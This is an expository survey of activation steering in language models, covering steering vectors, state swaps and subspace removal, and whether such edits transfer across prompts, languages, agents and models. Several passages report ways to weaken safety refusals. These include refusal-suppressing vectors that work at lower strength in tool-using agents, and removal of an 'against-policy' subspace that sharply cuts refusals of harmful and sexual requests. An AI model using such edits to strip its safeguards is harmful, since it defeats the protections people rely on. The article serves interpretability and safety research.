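# Control interfaces in neural representations: whether interventions transfer across tasks and models

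## Interventions, subspaces and what counts as transfer

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate calculations, whose results are called activations. People usually change a language model's behaviour by rewording the prompt or retraining the model. An intervention instead changes the activations while the model runs, leaving the prompt and the model's weights as they are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from 2024, in which researchers found an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened that feature, the model's text shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

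Researchers usually find an intervention in one model, on one kind of prompt, and it may not work elsewhere. A control interface would be a subspace, or some other handle on the activations, where one kind of edit has a predictable effect across many tasks or in many models. This would be useful because models go out of date, and researchers who found a handle in an old model have to start again with the new one. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe does not change overnight while researchers are still gathering evidence. Transfer also matters for safety. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, includes the questions of when constraints on what a model learns "generalize across architectures, scales, and training regimes", and when edits to internal features have advantages over ordinary training on behaviour.

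### Activations and the residual stream

The language models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update to each list and adds it to that list. Within a layer, attention moves information from one token's list to another's, and the rest of the layer processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine the probability of each token coming next.

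*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original list plus the output of every layer so far. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, which is a list h of d numbers. For a small model, d is in the hundreds, and for a large one it can reach the tens of thousands.

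The geometric vocabulary comes from treating a list of d numbers as a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space, ignoring its length, so (1, 0) and (5, 0) have the same direction. A subspace is the set of all points one can reach by combining a few directions. Two directions give a plane, which is a very small part of a space with thousands of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention, often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can use separate subspaces of the same stream without interfering. What one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. If a trait has a subspace mostly to itself, an edit there could change the trait and little else.

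### Adding a vector and swapping a state

The commonest recipe for an intervention needs nothing harder than an average. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, use honesty as an example. A researcher runs the model on inputs that instruct it to be honest and on others that instruct it to lie, records the activation for each at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

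v = (mean of h over examples with the trait) − (mean of h over examples without it)

Whatever the two sets share, such as their grammar or subject matter, largely cancels. Whatever else separates them does not cancel. If the honest examples also happen to be longer, v contains some length. This difference of means is a steering vector, and on new inputs the researcher adds it to the activation:

h′ = h + a·v

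The number a is the steering strength, and a negative a steers in the opposite direction. The later layers process h′ as they would have processed h.

Steering pushes every input in the same direction. A state swap is more particular. The researcher runs the model on two inputs and puts the activation from one in place of the activation from the other. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is" and receives, at the word "France", the activation it had computed for "Italy" in another sentence. If it now answers "Rome", the swapped state carried the identity of the country. The swap can also cover just a subspace. With h for the activation under repair and g for the donor's,

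h′ = (I − P)·h + P·g

where P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the subspace, and I leaves a vector as it is. If h = (2, 1), g = (5, 7) and the subspace is the first axis, the result is (5, 1). Lee and colleagues write out a version in which the subspace is learned: an optimiser finds a rotation of the whole space, the researcher swaps a number of rotated coordinates fixed in advance, and the inverse rotation puts everything back.

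### Two hypotheses

The hope that edits like these will transfer rests on two ideas. The older one is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions. It goes back at least to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a small language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three things people had meant by the hypothesis. On the subspace reading, the differences between all pairs like "king" and "queen" lie along one line. On the measurement reading, a linear function of the activation gives the probability that, say, the output will be in French. On the intervention reading, adding an English-to-French vector switches the output language and changes nothing else.

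Park and colleagues proved that the three agree if angles are measured in a suitable way. Their proof covers only the last layer, and Lee and colleagues find it puzzling that experiments keep reporting the best steering in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues also distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. The strong form, that all features are directions, has counterexamples such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is hard to refute. Use of the phrase has still grown, by their count from 11 new papers in 2023 to 447 in 2025.

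The second idea comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained separately, on different data and even different media, converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The main measure of similarity is the number of nearest neighbours an item has in common across two networks. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more benchmark tasks represented images more similarly to one another. On captioned Wikipedia images, better language models also agreed more closely with vision models.

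Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They showed that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores by chance alone, and corrected for this by shuffling which items were paired and measuring the score that remained. After the correction, most of the convergence on whole-space measures disappeared, but networks still agreed on which inputs are near each other. Both papers compare how networks arrange inputs, and neither reports editing an activation in one network to see what happened in another.

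### Across tasks and across models

Lee and colleagues argue that researchers can test a claim about linear representation only once they specify a model, a location in that model, a feature and a set of inputs. "Transfer" can mean changing the inputs while keeping the same model, as in transfer across tasks and contexts, or changing the model itself, and usually the location as well.

Within one model, the weights stay the same across tasks, so a vector at a given layer keeps its coordinates. It can still fail on a new task if it reflects quirks of the examples it was derived from, or if the later layers don't use that direction for that task. A second model may have activations with a different number of dimensions, or may not represent the concept at all. Even if it does, it may use different coordinates. A vector might therefore raise honesty on quiz questions in five models but have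 no effect on honesty in long conversations, or work on every task in its original model but fail in another.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) warn in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the coordinates of two layers in the same model need not correspond, even though the layers' vectors have equal length. They note that researchers often copy vectors between layers as if the coordinates matched.

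### An example in two dimensions

Suppose model A's activations have only two numbers, the first for how polite the text is and the second for how French it is. The steering vector for politeness is v = (1, 0). Adding v to the activation (2, 1) gives (3, 1), which represents text that is more polite but no more French.

Model B gives the same output as A for every input, but its coordinates are A's turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, so (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B. The same sentence therefore has activation (−1, 2) in B. B's later layers read politeness from the second number and Frenchness from the first with its sign reversed, which gives politeness 2 and Frenchness 1, as in A.

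| Edit | Resulting activation | Politeness | Frenchness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no edit | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| A plus (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| B, no edit | (−1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| B plus the copied vector (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| B plus the rotated vector (0, 1) | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1 |

The copied vector leaves politeness where it was and makes the text less French. The rotated vector does what v did at home.

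Real transformers permit this kind of rotation. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Park and colleagues make a related point about the last layer. Training there constrains only the products of activations with word vectors, so an invertible change to one leaves the probabilities the same if a change to the other cancels it. In practice, trained coordinates are not completely arbitrary, though this does not make them match between models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the coordinates carry some special significance and provisionally attributed this to Adam, a standard training algorithm.

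Suppose B's activations are also all shifted by a constant t. This doesn't affect a difference of means, because t appears in both averages and cancels, as Yao and colleagues point out. But a state swap transfers a whole activation, so it has to include the shift. With actual models, researchers aren't given the rotation, so they have to estimate it by fitting a map to activations from both models.

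In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) took small language models, each trained on a single language, and used one model's activation for a sentence to look up the translation among another model's activations. The lookup succeeded 0.2% of the time in the original coordinates and 88.7% of the time after they applied a fitted rotation.

### Four claims of rising strength

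When someone reports that two models share a representation, they may mean any of these:

1. The geometry is similar: inputs that lie close together in one model lie close together in the other.
2. A concept can be read out of both models' activations.
3. An edit carried from one model to the other has an effect there.
4. The carried edit works as well as a native one, meaning one found in the target model itself.

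Similar geometry is weak evidence even for read-out. A similarity score sums over everything that varies between inputs, and Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few high-variance components dominated the score they use, centered kernel alignment (CKA). Two models could represent topic and sentence length similarly, differ completely on a property that contributes little variance, such as whether a statement is true, and still score well. CKA also doesn't help transfer an edit, because it is designed to be unaffected by rotation. In Zhou and colleagues' data, it was 0.713 both before and after the rotation that raised the lookup's success rate from almost zero to nearly nine in ten.

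Read-out does not establish an effect, because the network may not use the information that can be read from it. The usual tool is a linear probe, a formula w·h fitted to predict the concept from the activation h. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a representation has formed, which a probe can detect, from whether the rest of the network uses it, which only an intervention can detect. Suppose a network has two coordinates that rise and fall together, but its output depends only on the first. A probe on the second coordinate predicts the output well, even though adding to that coordinate does not change the output.

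Probes and steering vectors also behave differently under a change of coordinates, although both are lists of d numbers. If model C doubles A's first coordinate, the steering vector (1, 0) has to become (2, 0) to have the same effect, but a probe's weight of 1 on that coordinate has to become ½. Yao and colleagues give the rules as v′ = M·v for steering vectors and w′ = M⁻ᵀ·w for probes, where M is an invertible matrix that takes A's activations to C's and M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse. The two rules agree when M is a rotation, which is perhaps why the difference is easy to miss.

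Recovery measures the last gap, between having an effect and matching a native edit. It is the transferred intervention's effect divided by the native one's, with both effects measured as changes from a baseline. In one test, Zhou and colleagues gave a German model activations from a prompt about a different country and counted how often the probability of that country's capital rose. It rose in 98% of cases with the German model's own activations, 85% with rotated activations from an English model, and about 50% with random activations. Using the random level as the baseline, recovery is (85 − 50)/(98 − 50), or 73%. This is fairer than dividing 85 by 98, which ignores the baseline and gives 87%. Unrotated English activations scored below chance in all the languages tested. Zhou and colleagues suspect that these activations act as a coherent signal pointing in the wrong direction, much as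 the copied vector did in B.

Recovery can also be misleading, because when the native vector has little effect, a transferred vector with an equally small effect still scores full recovery. Papers should therefore report the native effect alongside the ratio.

### Controls

A claim of transfer needs at least five comparisons, all of them in the target model.

- The first is the unsteered model on the same prompts. Some fraction of its answers will show the trait anyway.
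- A random direction of equal length shows how much any push of that size would do. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) has a sobering case. On a set of school mathematics problems in many languages, vectors made for each language brought accuracy to 65.87%, and random vectors of matched length brought it to 62.43%. The experimenters had searched over layers, strengths and positions for the best setting, and such a search can partly adapt even a random direction.
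- A native vector, made in the target model from the same kind of examples, supplies the denominator for recovery.
- A sweep of strengths is necessary because a given value of a means different things in different places. Yao and colleagues note that some methods rescale their vectors before use and others do not, and that activations grow longer from layer to layer. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tuned a separately for every method and model and compared methods by how far the edit had moved the activation. A transferred vector that fails at one strength may only have been too short.
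- The last check is that general ability survives. A model pushed hard enough towards politeness may produce polite nonsense, so the experimenter should also measure fluency, relevance to the prompt and scores on unrelated tasks.

Studies disagree about how much damage interventions usually do. Wehner and colleagues surveyed more than 130 papers and concluded that editing representations tends not to damage a model's abilities much and often controls behaviour better than prompting does. Bhalla and colleagues tested several methods on four models, using 210 open-ended prompts chosen to make steering easy, and found that interventions often reduced coherence and did worse than asking for the desired output in the prompt.

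## Steering vectors moved between tasks within one model

A steering vector reused within one model doesn't have to be mapped to another model's representations, but it can still fail in a new setting. Researchers have tested changes ranging from rewording a question to giving the model tools and a task, and rewording matters least.

### Function vectors and reworded prompts

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", it will probably continue with "late" without being told to give opposites. A function vector is a steering vector that replaces the examples. When researchers add it to the model's activations on a prompt containing only "early:", the model answers much as if the examples were there.

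Todd and colleagues introduced the term "function vector" in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) and built these vectors from the outputs of attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts that contained examples of a task. Then they took prompts with scrambled examples, from which the model could not work out the task, and replaced one head's output with that head's average. If the probability of the right answer rose, that head carried information about the task. A small number of heads had most of the effect, and the sum of their averages was the function vector.

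Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used a plain difference of means, subtracting the average activation on 15 prompts without examples from the average on 15 prompts with correct ones. The study covers 12 tasks and six models, which are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task has eight templates, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". Nadaf tested every vector on its own template and on the other seven, which makes 4,032 ordered pairs of templates across the tasks and models. These are the results for the base version of Llama, leaving out three tasks on which steering or transfer was too weak to report or which Nadaf did not include in the comparison:

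| Task | Accuracy on the vector's own template | Average accuracy on other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Capital of a country | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Capitalise a word | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Colour of an object | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| First letter | 35.7% | 34.0% |

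Only the Spanish vectors lost more than ten points, and Nadaf traces that loss to a few templates whose vectors were already weak. The style of the template made no difference, since vectors moved between a question and a formula did as well as vectors moved between two questions.

These accuracies overstate the effect of steering because Nadaf reports the best result over all layers and strengths, and because every template names its task, so the model would get some answers right without a vector. The fair measure is the improvement over the same prompts without steering, which averaged 25 to 41 points depending on the model. The baselines were the unsteered model with no examples and with five, so they don't show what effect a random vector of the same size would have.

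Steered accuracy varies much more between models than between templates. In the hypernym task, the model must name the category a thing belongs to, such as "animal" for "dog". With the same recipe and templates, steered accuracy on this task was 90.2% in the base version of Gemma and 8.5% in the base version of Llama. Steering a model to capitalise a word worked at least moderately well in Llama and Gemma and almost never in Mistral. Nadaf found that accuracy without steering or examples correlated with steered accuracy at 0.72 to 0.87, and concluded that function vectors redirect abilities a model already has. Part of that correlation is to be expected whether or not this is true, because a model that can complete "The opposite of hot is" unaided will usually also complete it when steered. But the conclusion fits the other evidence. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests,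 raised steered accuracy by 21 points in Llama, and reversing the letters of a word stayed hard in every model.

Vectors that did well on their own template usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. The angle between two templates' vectors barely predicted transfer. After Nadaf controlled for task, the cosine of that angle explained at most an additional 1.1% of the variation in transfer. A pilot study with three tasks had reported a correlation of −0.572 between cosine and transfer, which would mean that more similar vectors transfer worse, but this correlation disappeared with 12 tasks.

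Nadaf had also expected steering to fail wherever the answer could not be read from the model's activations. To test this, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final token-scoring step to activations from earlier layers. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the lens could recover almost nothing at any layer of the unsteered model. Only 3 combinations were of the kind Nadaf had predicted. On capitals in base Llama, the best steering reached 88.0%, while the right city was among the lens's top ten tokens for 5.6% of countries. A small trained network could recover the answer in half of the 10 cases. The vectors decode into fragments of words even when they steer with over 90% accuracy, so they probably act more like instructions than answers. Screening candidate vectors by decoding them would therefore discard good ones.

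### Language vectors moved between benchmarks

A vector for a language should be easy to reuse across tasks, because the language stays the same whether the subject is arithmetic or logic. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, the model sees worked examples in English and then a question in another language. To make the Swahili vector, the researchers ran the model on matching sets of questions and answers in English and Swahili, averaged the activations over all tokens in each set, and took the difference. They then added the vector to the activations for the prompt, which worked best when they added it only to the English examples. They chose the layer, strength and position using separate validation questions.

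They moved these vectors among three benchmarks in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MGSM contains school mathematics problems, MSVAMP contains simpler arithmetic word problems, and XNLI contains pairs of sentences where the model must judge whether one follows from the other. Each row below averages over the languages that both benchmarks share, so the starting points differ. The last column shows recovery calculated from these averages.

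| Vector from | Tested on | No steering | Native vector | Moved vector | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | MGSM | 73.64 | 76.53 | 77.04 | 118% |
| MGSM | XNLI | 75.19 | 75.92 | 75.96 | 105% |
| MSVAMP | MGSM | 71.69 | 74.34 | 72.22 | 20% |
| MGSM | MSVAMP | 75.18 | 76.68 | 75.18 | 0% |
| XNLI | MSVAMP | 76.05 | 77.63 | 75.83 | below zero |
| MSVAMP | XNLI | 75.19 | 75.92 | 74.04 | below zero |

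Half of the transfers did no better than leaving the model unsteered. Vectors transferred without loss only between MGSM and XNLI, and all four transfers to or from MSVAMP did badly. This is strange, because MGSM and MSVAMP are both mathematics benchmarks, and one would expect them to share more with each other than with XNLI. The experimenters have no explanation. The 105% is weak evidence of transfer, because there was hardly any specific effect to recover. In a separate comparison on XNLI, this model scored 75.51 with native vectors and 75.32 with random ones.

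Transfer between two mathematics datasets gave a clearer result. The experimenters computed the vectors and chose all settings on MathOctopus, then tested on MGSM. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 65.9%. Vectors and settings from MGSM itself raised it to 67.9%, so the transferred ones achieved 55% of that gain.

To find out how much of a gain belongs to the language, they also steered each language with the wrong vector. This test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MGSM, with every vector rescaled to the length of the native one:

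| Vector | Average accuracy over 12 languages |
|---|---|
| None | 61.01 |
| The language's own | 65.87 |
| Nearest other language | 63.59 |
| Random | 62.43 |
| Most distant language | 62.10 |

The own-language vector gained 4.9 points. A random vector gained 1.4, so about 3.4 points of the own-language gain, or 70%, are specific to the language. The nearest language's vector beat a random one by 1.2 points, so a related language supplies perhaps a third of the language-specific gain. The most distant language's vector did slightly worse than random.

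Results for individual languages are less consistent. Galician scored nearly as well with Catalan's vector (71.43) as with its own (73.81), but Catalan gained nothing from Galician's. German did best with the French vector. Scores move in steps of 1.19 points, which implies 84 test questions per language, so a difference of one or two steps between languages means very little. The averages cover about a thousand questions, on which the nearest language's vector produced about a dozen more correct answers than a random direction.

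### Concept vectors across human languages

Researchers can also change the language of the prompt to test vectors for concepts unrelated to language. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), by Daniel Beaglehole, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, covers hundreds of concepts in language, vision-language and reasoning models. Its method, the Recursive Feature Machine, trains a predictor to tell activations with a concept from activations without it, finds the directions to which the predictor is most sensitive, and repeats the training with more weight on those directions. Beaglehole and colleagues describe their concept vectors as "remarkably transferable across human languages". ScienceBlog reports that a vector for the concept of a conspiracy theorist, derived entirely from English data, also worked in Chinese.

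The success has a plausible geometric explanation. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built concept vectors from matched pairs of stories in five languages, with one story expressing the concept and the other its opposite. The difference between the two stories pointed in a slightly different direction in Mandarin than in the other four languages. In the middle layers, this offset was 9–12% as long as the vector averaged over all five languages, so it would tilt the vector by less than seven degrees even if it were at right angles to the concept. The tilt is consistent enough for a classifier to tell Mandarin story pairs from the rest, but a vector tilted by seven degrees still has more than 99% of its length along the concept's direction.

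A steering effect that carries over to another language can still have worse side effects there. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted interventions for 500 concepts in two Gemma models and used English prompts to choose one strength for each method. They then tested the text concepts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They measured retention by dividing the average improvement in these four languages by the improvement in English. Improvement is the gain in a combined score. Each answer gets 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the request and how fluent it is, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the three. Low scores therefore reduce the total more than they would in an ordinary average. An answer with 2 for the concept and 1 for each of the others gets 1.2 instead of 1.33, and a zero on any of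 the three makes the total zero.

Yang and colleagues found that the concept often came through in the new languages, but relevance and fluency fell further than they had in English. Someone who checked only for the concept would count these cases as successful transfers. The steering strength that was right for English was apparently too high for the other languages, or at least no longer the best compromise.

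### Behaviour vectors that work on average

Function vectors are for tasks with right answers. Many of the vectors that interest safety researchers are for less well-defined behaviours, such as flattery, willingness to accept shutdown or a personality trait, and these have worked less reliably. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) showed this. According to Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), the 2024 paper found that the effect of one vector varied a great deal from input to input. Some behaviours could hardly be steered at all, and even for the others the vector had no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on some. It also often failed to generalise when the prompts changed.

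An average effect can hide inputs on which a vector does the opposite of what was intended. For example, a vector that raises a score by 2 points on 70 inputs and lowers it by 1 point on the other 30 has an average effect of +1.1. Nadaf's figures are compatible with such reversals too. Average accuracy on a task almost never fell below the unsteered level, but steering could still have made the model get some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it.

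Braun's thesis examines why steering is more reliable for some behaviours than for others. It covers 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, all tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and identifies two geometric properties that predict reliable steering.

The first is agreement among the training examples. The steering vector is the average difference in activations between paired examples with and without the behaviour. Suppose one dataset has two pairs, with differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and another has two pairs, with differences (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both give the steering vector (1, 0). Each difference has a cosine of 0.995 with that vector in the first dataset but only 0.45 in the second, so the vector describes the pairs in the first dataset much better. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the cosines were high.

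The second property is separation, meaning whether examples with and without the behaviour form two distinct groups or overlap when their activations are projected onto the steering direction. Steering was more reliable when the groups were better separated. Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This seems right, but both measurements describe the examples used to make the vector. Researchers may be able to use them to identify unreliable vectors in similar settings, but not to confirm that a vector will work in a setting the examples don't resemble.

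Braun also made vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one was usually hard to steer with the others. This agrees with Nadaf's finding that the cosine between two function vectors predicts little about transfer. It is also consistent with Braun's use of cosines, which compares examples within one training set rather than two finished vectors. In an extreme case that Nadaf cites, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all made one model write code. Two vectors that look unrelated may therefore produce the same behaviour.

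### From chat to agents

Researchers usually choose a steering strength on single chat prompts. Companies increasingly run the same models as agents, which plan, call tools, read the results and continue over many turns. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested whether a given strength has the same effect in both settings, using vectors that either suppressed or induced refusals. The agent worked in a ReAct loop, a common format in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. The instruction was identical in both settings, and the tools were dummies that always gave the same replies.

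Pinto borrows terms from pharmacology, where researchers plot a drug's effect against its dose. Here, the dose is the steering strength. Potency describes how small a dose is needed, and is usually measured by the midpoint, or EC50, the dose that gives half of the full effect. Efficacy is the largest effect possible at any dose. For steering, Pinto also requires the text to remain coherent, because gibberish is neither a refusal nor compliance.

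People often summarise a change of setting by one ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat. A single ratio can't separate a change in the vector's maximum effect from a change in its potency, meaning how little strength it needs to reach half that maximum. Suppose, as an invented example, that the effect in chat at strength a is a²/(a² + 16), which has a maximum of 100% and reaches half of it at a strength of 4. In the agent, the effect is 0.8·a²/(a² + 4), so the maximum falls to 80%, but the vector reaches half of it at a strength of only 2.

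| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 64% | 1.3 |
| 16 | 94% | 79% | 0.8 |

A researcher who tested only at strength 2 would report that agents double the effect, and one who tested only at strength 16 would report that they weaken it. Neither could tell from a single result that two things had changed in opposite directions.

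Something similar happened in all five of the cases in which Pinto computed the ratio at many strengths. In Qwen2.5-7B, for a vector that induced refusals, it ran from 10.05 at one strength to 0.84 at another. The same ratio can also come from opposite changes. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both had ratios close to 1 at certain strengths, although Llama needed a higher dose in the agent and Qwen a lower one. Pinto therefore compares midpoints:

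| Model and purpose of the vector | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in the agent | Agent as a share of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B, suppress | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, suppress | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |

The last column can be compared between models, but the raw strengths cannot, as Gemma's row shows. Three of the five models needed clearly less strength in the agent. Llama needed more, though its interval includes zero under a stricter rule about which strengths to count, and the small Qwen model showed no clear change. The fitted ceilings agreed to within 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pinto declines to call that equal efficacy, because a vector that suppresses refusals brings them close to zero in both settings,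 however many there were at the start.

The analysis excludes two further cases, including one in which the fitted curve was misleading. In OLMo-2-7B, a vector that induced refusals worked almost perfectly in the agent at strength 30, but at 43 the measured effect dropped to zero because the text had become incoherent. The curve-fitting program included this drop in the response curve and put the midpoint at 37, compared with 17 in chat, which would have been the largest loss of potency in the study. Reading the midpoint directly from the data points gives a small gain in potency instead.

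These results mean that a vector validated only in chat will probably still do something in an agent, but the effect of the chosen strength has to be measured again. A strength that hardly weakens refusals in conversation might weaken them a lot once the model has tools. There is no reliable way to forecast the shift yet. Pinto registered a method for doing so, but it failed on new data. Pinto also did not run the planned experiment of editing the agent's format piece by piece, so nobody knows which part of the agent setting moves the midpoint.

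### From questionnaires to risky choices

Changing a steering vector's strength can't help if the vector has no effect on the target behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared what steered models said about their appetite for risk with what they did. The models answered a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to do specific risky things, and played two games from psychology. In one, the player turns over cards for points until stopping or hitting a loss. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that earns more with each pump but may burst.

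They made vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families. The first used instructions about a game, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible". The second used the model's own play, taking its average activation on boards where it would turn many cards and subtracting the average on boards where it would turn few. The third used descriptions of a risk-loving person, and the fourth used descriptions of a broad personality profile that never mentions risk. They added each vector at the same layers and at a matched strength during the questionnaires and the games, in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

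Kocielnik and colleagues steered each model with eight random directions and took the standard deviation of the results. They counted a vector as working only if its effect was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. The table gives the median effect in these standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices in the games | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
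| Instructions about a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the descriptions and profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests on questionnaires and in none of 40 on the games. Vectors from the model's own choices showed the reverse pattern, passing all 16 tests on the games. The experimenters varied the strength from half the standard value to eight times it, also testing random vectors at each strength, and the pattern held. So this isn't another case of the potency problem, in which a vector works but at a different strength.

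Vectors made from instructions about a game seemed to affect both, which would make them the only candidate for a shared control. But an instruction to flip as many cards as possible is also an instruction to prefer large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues made twelve vectors for such shortcuts, mostly cues about quantity, and removed each steering vector's components along them. The instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on the games and no longer passed the threshold, while vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. The experimenters acknowledge the objection that preferring more cards is part of risk-taking in a card game, so the removal also takes out some of the risk-taking itself. Even so, the result leaves little reason to think that the instruction vectors captured a general disposition.

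The vectors that changed choices so strongly were not general risk vectors either, since they kept only 7% of their effect on the game they didn't come from. Perhaps they represent what a promising board looks like in one game, which would change the number of cards turned without involving any attitude to risk. A researcher who tested such a vector only on the card game would have seen one of the largest effects in the study and might reasonably have called it a risk vector.

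The vectors that changed models' choices were nearly perpendicular to those that changed their questionnaire answers, so Kocielnik and colleagues could also add one of each at the same time. When the two vectors had matching signs, self-description and play shifted together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the sign of the questionnaire vector, models described themselves as cautious while taking more risk, or the reverse, in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. A questionnaire is therefore a poor way to validate a vector meant to change what a model does.

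## When several behaviours share a subspace

Kocielnik and colleagues could steer self-description and risky play separately, but other behaviours are harder to separate. If a model's refusals to write phishing emails and to copy out song lyrics depend on the same few directions, an edit meant for one will also change the other, which is an unwanted kind of transfer.

### Scoring an edit on other behaviours

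Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured side effects of this kind in six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main dataset has 100 requests in each of five categories that a model might refuse: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive or malicious, and against platform policy. They repeated the analysis on eight categories from a jailbreak dataset, whose requests safety-trained models should also refuse. They then applied it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user claims, which they divided into geography, history, mathematics, science and opinions. They call each category a behaviour. They didn't test whether editing refusal changes sycophancy, so all their side effects are between kinds of refusal or between kinds of sycophancy.

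To estimate a refusal category's subspace, Sharma and colleagues ran each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. Subtracting one last-token activation from the other gives one difference per request. They subtracted the average difference, which would be an ordinary steering vector, from each of these and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The category's subspace is the plane spanned by the top two directions. It describes how the difference between complying and refusing varies from request to request, so it may contain little of the ordinary refusal vector.

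The intervention removes the plane from the activation, h′ = (I − P)·h, where P again keeps only the part in the plane. Sharma and colleagues then gave the model new requests from every category, told it to begin with REFUSE or COMPLY, and recorded the decision margin:

margin = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

When the margin falls by 1, the odds of refusing shrink by a factor of about 2.7. These are the changes in Gemma-2-9B when they removed each plane eight layers from the output:

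| Plane removed | Against-policy requests | Deceptive | Harmful | Sexual | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | −8.17 | −7.82 | −6.71 | −7.78 | −8.73 |
| Deceptive | −7.86 | −7.86 | −6.99 | −7.55 | −7.25 |
| Harmful | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.47 | −0.34 | −0.23 |
| Sexual | +0.70 | +1.03 | +1.31 | +0.98 | +0.31 |
| Copyright | +3.44 | +3.12 | +2.85 | +3.19 | +3.84 |

The effect of removing a plane depends mainly on which plane is removed and only slightly on the kind of request. Removing the against-policy plane cuts the odds of refusing by a factor of more than 800 for every kind of request, while removing the harmful plane barely changes them, even for harmful requests. We would expect this if all five planes act, with different strengths, on a single decision to refuse or comply.

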